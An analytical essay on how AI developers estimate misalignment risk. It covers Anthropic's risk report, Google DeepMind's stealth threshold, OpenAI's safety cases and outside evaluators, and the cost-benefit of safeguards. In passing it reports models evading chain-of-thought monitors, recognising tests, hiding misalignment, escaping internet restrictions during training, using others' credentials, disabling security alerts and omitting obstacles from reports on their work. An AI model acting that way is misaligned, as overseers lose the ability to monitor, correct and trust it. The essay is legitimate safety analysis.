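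**Unknown, pervasive misalignment.** Anthropic gives four arguments that this is very unlikely:

- Earlier Claude models had similar training and showed no sign of it, which makes it "unlikely".
- Researchers have deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, and the results weren't subtle. This makes it "somewhat unlikely" that Anthropic has missed such a model, though the company is less sure of this since the Hugging Face attack.
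- The particular training that these models received is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
- Anthropic's tests of the models' alignment found no sign of it, which again makes it "unlikely".

None of these arguments alone shows that misalignment is "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how well they combine. Suppose each one would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their previous value. If the four arguments are independent, together they cut the odds to 1/81 of their starting value. But at least the first and last arguments assume that misalignment would be visible. Both might fail if a model could hide its misalignment well, so together they provide very little more evidence against that possibility than either does alone.

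Anthropic is less confident about unknown, context-dependent misalignment. It makes weaker versions of the same four arguments, and it adds that current models aren't capable enough to get right everything that a catastrophe would require.

Context-dependent misalignment is arguably the most important category, because it includes deceptive alignment. Zvi points out that the model's confidence that it is not in a test, or that it has a lot to gain, could trigger the bad behaviour. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, and thinks it might be more dangerous. A model that misbehaves only when it has a lot to gain will do its damage when the stakes are highest.

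Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably need many attempts, and that the company would detect at least one of them and could then respond in time. If a company has a 30% chance of catching each of 10 independent attempts, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. But if all ten attempts go through the same blind spot, the company may catch none. Zvi adds that an attempt at catastrophe might look much like the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates, so catching one might not alert the company.

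Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment. This caution is justified because the misaligned models that pass a test are harder to catch than average. Suppose that 5 of the 50 misaligned models in the earlier example have strong covert capabilities, and that the test catches 20% of those but 80% of the other 45. Four covert models and nine others pass, which raises the covert share of the misaligned models from a tenth to nearly a third. Safeguards that work well against the average misaligned model may therefore work much less well against the ones that remain. Zvi would reject even Anthropic's cautious claim, on the grounds that a company is unlikely to have guarded against something it failed to detect.

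The argument also depends on two more claims. The first is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. Zvi objects that dealing with eight known dangers isn't good evidence about unknown ones. The second is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because it would be hard to do undetected and few people would want to.

### What "low" means

Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Zvi, Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

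This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, since an estimate should allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose an argument implies a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken and the risk is really 1 in 100. The overall risk is then:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000

That is eleven times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

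Anthropic's stated limitations are all ways this could happen. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities or propensities might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Covert capabilities, test recognition and hard-to-find misalignment could easily occur together, since a model that recognises tests well is also better able to hide its capabilities and misalignment. Anthropic doesn't quantify any of these limitations, so readers can't tell how much of the rise from "very low" to "low" they account for.

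The ratings are too vague to serve as a threshold. Zvi observes that there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and would lean towards "medium" himself. He also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could hardly have been "very low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. In June, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the summary of Mythos 5's system card from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The mistake was minor, but if the two sections had given probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, readers would have known how much the correction changed the estimate.

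Numbers would have drawbacks too, because a figure like 1 in 9,000 looks far more precise than the evidence allows. A company could instead publish a range, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 this year". That would reflect the uncertainty, and readers could tell when the company and its critics disagree about the risk and when they are using the same word differently.

Anthropic's estimate for biological weapons had an error that was easier to find and correct. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build such weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic could identify the gap and count the conversations. In the same part of the report, it also retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". If Anthropic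 had made an equivalent error about misalignment, for example by missing that a model had been hiding its aims since February, it would have no such list of conversations to count.

### Outside review

Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one when the August report came out, and Zvi thought it should at least do so next time.

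METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

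A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether its evidence supports its conclusions, but not whether Anthropic left anything out. METR saw more than the report when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions among its evidence. Reviewers needed that access at least as much for the misalignment section, because so much of its argument is that Anthropic looked and found nothing, and an outsider can't judge that without knowing how thoroughly Anthropic looked.

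Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Zvi reports that Claude was concerned that Anthropic may have shaped its models to do well on the alignment tests it relies on, and he shares this concern. The criticism is useful whoever makes it, but Claude's approval would count for much less because the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

### OpenAI's unpublished estimates

OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, as it does for weapons and cyberattacks, but the framework contains no such estimate. The framework defines severe harm, which is half of a risk threshold, but does not state how likely such harm must be for OpenAI to consider the risk unacceptable. A reader cannot work out a probability from the tiers for loss of control either, because they describe abilities.

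OpenAI promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. Publishing those conditions would be useful even without a number. For example, OpenAI might say that its case depends on people reading a model's reasoning, and would fail if the model could do hard tasks without writing its reasoning down. Outsiders could then watch for that change. Currently, they can't criticise OpenAI's estimate claim by claim, as they can with Anthropic's argument.

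### Using rough estimates

A developer may not need a precise estimate to make a decision. If it can show that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 and its limit is 1 in 10,000, it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 50 million. It can also use upper bounds to decide which factor to reduce. In the example with three factors, the upper bound was 1 in 1,000, ten times this limit. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the developer could try to prove that its model is less likely to be misaligned, which is hard. Or it could restrict what the model has access to until the chance of a serious opportunity is below 1%, which it can check much more easily.

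The weakness of upper bounds on risk is that they depend on judgement. Someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 50% won't accept an upper bound of 10%. Bounds are most convincing when they rest on a model's clear inability to cause harm or on firm restrictions on its access. As models get more capable and companies give them more access, the upper bound that can be justified will rise, quite possibly above any limit that people would accept.

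Structured expert judgement is meant to make the remaining guesses less arbitrary. Typically, each expert gives an estimate privately, sees the others' estimates and reasoning, and then revises their own. Organisers can also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Using experts from outside the company also reduces the conflict of interest that worried participants in the Oxford survey.

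Asking experts to estimate a risk can't produce knowledge that none of them has. Experts can show that they are good at predicting a model's next test results, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. The combined estimate also depends heavily on how their answers are averaged. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric average, which gives equal weight to ratios, is 1%. Severity categories can also be too broad. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts a scale whose top level runs from a million deaths to an existential threat, so two experts could choose that level while imagining harms that differ several thousandfold.

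Comparing a model's risk with its predecessor's is often easier than estimating it from scratch. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Anthropic later called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models. The claim that the risk was higher was easier to defend than the claim that it was very low, because one can see that greater ability and autonomy raise the risk without knowing how large it was to begin with.

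Comparing a new model with an earlier one works badly if the earlier model was more dangerous than anyone realised, or if the new one differs from it in some way that matters. It can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each new model is 30% riskier than the last, no single increase looks alarming, but after eight models the risk is about eight times what it was. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new model with a fixed reference model as well as with its predecessor.

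## Combining triggers and placing the burden of proof

A low capability score can clear a model, and bad behaviour can count against one. High capability and good behaviour settle much less. A developer can therefore combine the triggers so that each does the part it is good at:

1. A fairly low capability level opens an assessment. So does an incident, or a plan to give the model broad permissions, even if the model is not very capable.
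2. The developer looks for signs of harmful propensities, lists everything the model will be able to reach, and tests the safeguards that stand in its way.
3. Those findings together determine what the developer must do, which may be nothing more, closer monitoring, narrower permissions, or keeping the model back.
4. The developer repeats the assessment when something it relied on changes, for instance after further training.

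Oversensitivity is acceptable in the first step because an unnecessary assessment wastes some staff time, while a model that is never assessed may go into use without anyone having considered whether it is misaligned. The safeguards in the third step can be far more burdensome, so the developer needs better evidence to choose among them.

### Two ways to accept the risk

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is probably the closest published example. The company treats the risk from a model as acceptable if the model has reached none of the framework's levels. A model reaches the stealth level, roughly, when it might get around basic oversight unnoticed. The company can then accept the risk if it judges either that its safeguards have made the remaining risk of significant harm acceptable, given the model's propensities, or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that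 a material risk would require. In both cases, it must also consider the model's security adequate.

Similarly, an employer whose bookkeeper could steal unnoticed can require a second signature on every payment or satisfy himself that she is honest.

The second option lets a company treat model A more leniently than model B, but it is riskier because a company that uses it may add no safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't define "very unlikely". The UN's climate panel uses those words for any probability below 10%. Under that definition, a model with a 9% chance of having dangerous propensities would qualify.

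Google DeepMind limits this option once a model reaches one of the levels for AI research. Good behaviour can still count in the model's favour but can't replace safeguards, and the company must write a safety case. But version 3.1 has no higher level for stealth, so a model could far exceed the stealth threshold and still qualify on its good behaviour, as long as it hadn't reached an AI research level.

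The rule also covers only external release and high-risk uses inside the company. Google DeepMind can keep training a model that meets neither condition, although training can be dangerous too. The OpenAI agent that got around its internet restrictions in September did so during a training run.

### What could support "very unlikely"

Apollo Research is about to look for this kind of evidence at OpenAI. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with the company on November 16. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A developer that established all four for a model would have a good case for "very unlikely".

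Evidence about training comes from the developer's own records, so a model can't make this evidence look better by behaving well in a test. But the evidence is only as reliable as the developer's search for flawed training tasks, and Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about the company's tasks.

The best evidence for the second claim is a determined search that finds no misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that try to make a model misbehave and adapt their next attempt to its response. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and making up replacement records without telling the user. If auditors this persistent found nothing, that would be better evidence than a pass on a fixed set of tests.

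Models that recognise tests would still be a problem. OpenAI studied models that often "metagame", or work out what a test measures and act accordingly. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often they ignored warnings. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. But a developer needs accurate rates to call a behaviour "very unlikely", and these tests did not provide them.

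Records of internal use avoid much of this problem because the tasks are real. In one case, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A tester probably wouldn't have thought of that scenario. But OpenAI points out that when a safeguard blocks a model, nobody learns what the model would have done next.

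The claim about monitors matters most, since a clean record in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence if the monitors couldn't have seen the misbehaviour. It also looks hardest to establish for OpenAI's newest models. In the system card that Zvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that it shows more signs of evaluation awareness.

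The second option is most plausible for a model that has only just reached the stealth level, because tests and monitors probably still work on it. The case for "very unlikely" weakens as the model gets better at hiding, which is a reason to set an upper limit on stealth for any model that qualifies this way.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI's autumn 2026 procedure starts during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that a "north star" and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

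The scale of the training run is enough to trigger the assessment, so no capability test is needed first. By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards only before deployment for models at the High level. Models at the Critical level also need them during development.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the post, a colleague of the people who write the safety case must look for holes in it, estimate the risk independently, and present the results in a "dissent report". Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must carry out a plan to pause all training that relied on it. This last rule is valuable because it makes permission to continue training depend on the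 reasons for which it was given.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the idea to a model's whole life. A model passes through three stages and needs a safety review to advance to the next:

- In research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access.
- In internal deployment, staff use the model for practical work and may give it access to Slack, code and internal systems. OpenAI now relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the systems around it.
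- In external deployment, the model becomes available to people and organisations more broadly.

At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is close to the combined design, except that access determines when a review takes place. Google DeepMind's first option for a model at the stealth level requires a similar judgement, but only before high-risk internal use or release.

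The research stage also has something like a written incident trigger. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

In the posts, OpenAI doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to pass each stage. It says only that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, "may" take part in reviewing its decisions.

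A revised Preparedness Framework could settle such points. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The new version did not seem to have appeared as of early December. In September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and the GPT-6.2 system card uses the existing High and Critical levels. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is not the promised rewrite, since it came out in May and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as remaining the foundation of its approach.

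### Who has to prove what

A rule can require safeguards when there is evidence that a model is dangerous, or it can require them unless there is evidence that the model is safe. The two versions differ only when the evidence is unclear, because the first then lets the developer proceed without safeguards. A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a danger is applying the second version, and so bears the burden of proof.

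Google DeepMind built this standard into the definition of its stealth level. OpenAI applied it to Astra's hacking ability on August 7, so the stricter requirements took effect before the company was sure that the model met the threshold. By September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that it did. Waiting for that result would have delayed the safeguards by more than three weeks.

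The standard also gives developers more reason to test their models. If safeguards were required only after evidence of danger, a company that ran few tests would find little evidence and have few duties. Under this standard, that company has to pay for safeguards it might not need until it has evidence of safety.

However, no developer could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because nobody can rule out that a capable model is misaligned. The standard needs a probability threshold below which the developer may ignore the danger, and that threshold should depend on how burdensome the safeguard is.

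### When a safeguard pays for itself

A safeguard is worth having if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Say it costs 1 unit and would reliably prevent a loss of 10,000 units. It breaks even at a probability *p* where:

*p* × 10,000 = 1, so *p* = 1 / 10,000

If the safeguard worked only half the time, the break-even probability would double to 1 in 5,000.

Available estimates may be too coarse to show which side of that line a model is on. The developer with three uncertain factors estimated a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The safeguard saves an average of 0.01 units at the low end of that range, which is 1% of its cost, and 10 units at the high end, which is ten times its cost.

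The developer can still decide without narrowing the range. Suppose it thinks that one of the two extremes is correct and gives the high one a weight of *w*. The safeguard breaks even when:

*w* × 0.001 + (1 − *w*) × 0.000001 = 0.0001, so *w* ≈ 0.1

The safeguard is therefore worthwhile unless the developer is more than about 90% sure that the low estimate is right. This threshold gives "cannot rule out" a usable meaning. It also explains why a small chance of a high risk can justify a precaution with minor drawbacks.

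The same reasoning doesn't justify every precaution. A safeguard that gives up 100 units of value, perhaps a long pause, breaks even at a probability of 1 in 100, so in this example even the high estimate would not justify it. If the developer had to take every possible measure against any danger it couldn't rule out, it would never release a capable model.

OpenAI has reported that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For a company that spends $1 billion a year running the models it monitors, monitoring would add $200 million a year. Stix and colleagues start to speak of "bounded" loss of control at a loss of $1.4 billion. To pay for itself, the monitoring would have to prevent a disaster of that size with a 1 in 7 chance of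 happening each year. For a loss of $2 trillion, the chance would only have to be 1 in 10,000. The monitoring also catches lesser misbehaviour, which lowers both break-even probabilities.

However, the company pays the whole cost of a safeguard but would bear only part of the loss. If 1% of the 10,000 units fell on the company and the rest on other people, its break-even probability would be 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than when everyone's losses are counted. Even an honest company with excellent estimates would protect the public too little if it considered only its own losses.

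### Four cases

The combined design and Google DeepMind's rule give different results in some simple cases. Here, "low" and "modest" capability mean below the stealth level, and "high" means above the stealth level but below the levels for AI research.

| Case | Google DeepMind's version 3.1 | The combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability, bad behaviour | Acceptable | Find the cause; limit access; test again after any gain in ability |
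| High capability, clean tests | Acceptable if harmful propensities are "very unlikely" or safeguards suffice | Apply the safeguards that its abilities and access call for; give some credit for realistic tests |
| High capability, bad behaviour | Acceptable only if safeguards suffice | Withhold wide access until the cause is clear and the safeguards hold against a model trying to beat them |
| Modest capability, wide access | Acceptable | Measure its error rate; check samples of its work; make its decisions reversible |

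In the first case, Google DeepMind's answer is nearly right, since a model that can't do serious harm doesn't need elaborate defences. But the bad behaviour could persist when further training makes the model more capable, and in the meantime the developer shouldn't use the model to monitor others. Google DeepMind's other safety practices might deal with this, and with the errors of a modestly capable model with wide access, but the framework itself requires nothing more in either case.

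The most difficult case is a capable model whose tests show no sign of misalignment, because it may be aligned or it may be hiding its misalignment. The combined design applies the same safeguards to both possibilities until the developer has evidence that can distinguish them, such as training records or results from tests that the model couldn't recognise as tests. If the model is aligned, the developer will have monitored it more than necessary, which is a fairly minor mistake.

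Real models don't always fit one row. Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public release at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI stepped up its monitoring and alignment checks, which is roughly the response in the third row, though Zvi doubts that the measures would be enough if it mattered most.

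### If the trigger always fires

A "cannot rule out" test stops distinguishing between models once all the leading ones are so capable that developers can't rule out the danger for any of them. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had become too capable for the company to show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

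That ambiguity is a serious problem if crossing a threshold has drastic consequences. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, a model at a higher threshold required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. The new policy removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do safety research.

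The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, though only in an "extreme emergency", and a later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny that a candid risk report won't.

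One reply to the objection is that the first step in the combined design doesn't need to separate safe models from dangerous ones. If every frontier model ends up needing an assessment, the trigger becomes a standing requirement, like the certification that every new airliner needs, even the safe ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases in this way.

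The later steps do need to distinguish higher-risk models from lower-risk ones, and graded responses make this possible. If the potential loss is 10,000 units, model A's risk of 1 in 20,000 gives an expected loss of 0.5 units, and model B's risk of 1 in 200 gives an expected loss of 50 units. A safeguard that costs 0.1 units and halves the risk is worth having for both. A second safeguard that costs 10 units and halves the remaining risk is worth adding only for B, because it would save 12.5 units for B but only about 0.1 for A. Even if the developer can't tell A from B, it can grade its safeguards by access, which it can measure.

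Grading also weakens the incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, because the first consequence is only an assessment. Grading doesn't help when a danger is so great that stopping is the only adequate response. A company in that position would face the problem Anthropic described, and would need its competitors to stop too.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed a common rule requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies don't lose out commercially. Developers would first have to demonstrate that people can monitor the model well enough. To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, according to Ziua News' *OpenAI propune limite pentru dezvoltarea superinteligenței artificiale* (2026).

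The proposal's main appeal is that it puts the burden of proof on every developer at once. Perplexity doesn't measure propensity or access, but that matters less if the threshold only determines when a developer has to make its case. So far this is only a proposal. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own latest model seems to be getting harder to monitor.

### Developers as their own judges

A burden of proof means little if the company that bears it also decides whether it has been met. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A company's internal assessors may also lose influence. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says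 the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The company can also change the rule. xAI dropped its ceiling on dishonesty, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Companies need some freedom to revise, because the first version of any such rule will contain mistakes. They could limit the temptation to weaken a rule by applying the old version to models already in training and having outsiders review any change that loosens a requirement.

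OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes help somewhat, since one worried executive can stop a training run. But everyone involved works for the company, so outside review matters more. OpenAI chose four groups for this in November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings because they are unfavourable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of the alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.

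Zvi welcomes these agreements but thinks they fall well short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired consider the arrangement a retreat from the pledge.

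A burden of proof needs that missing check more than any other. An assessor could read each safety case and dissent report, compare them with the underlying evidence, and state publicly whether the company had met its own standard before going ahead. OpenAI's guidelines already provide for auditors with enough access to verify a safety case, so the company could start by giving one of its four assessors that job.

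Courts may end up making companies justify some of their safety decisions. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but a company that expects to defend its decisions in court has a stronger reason to write down why it thought a model was safe.
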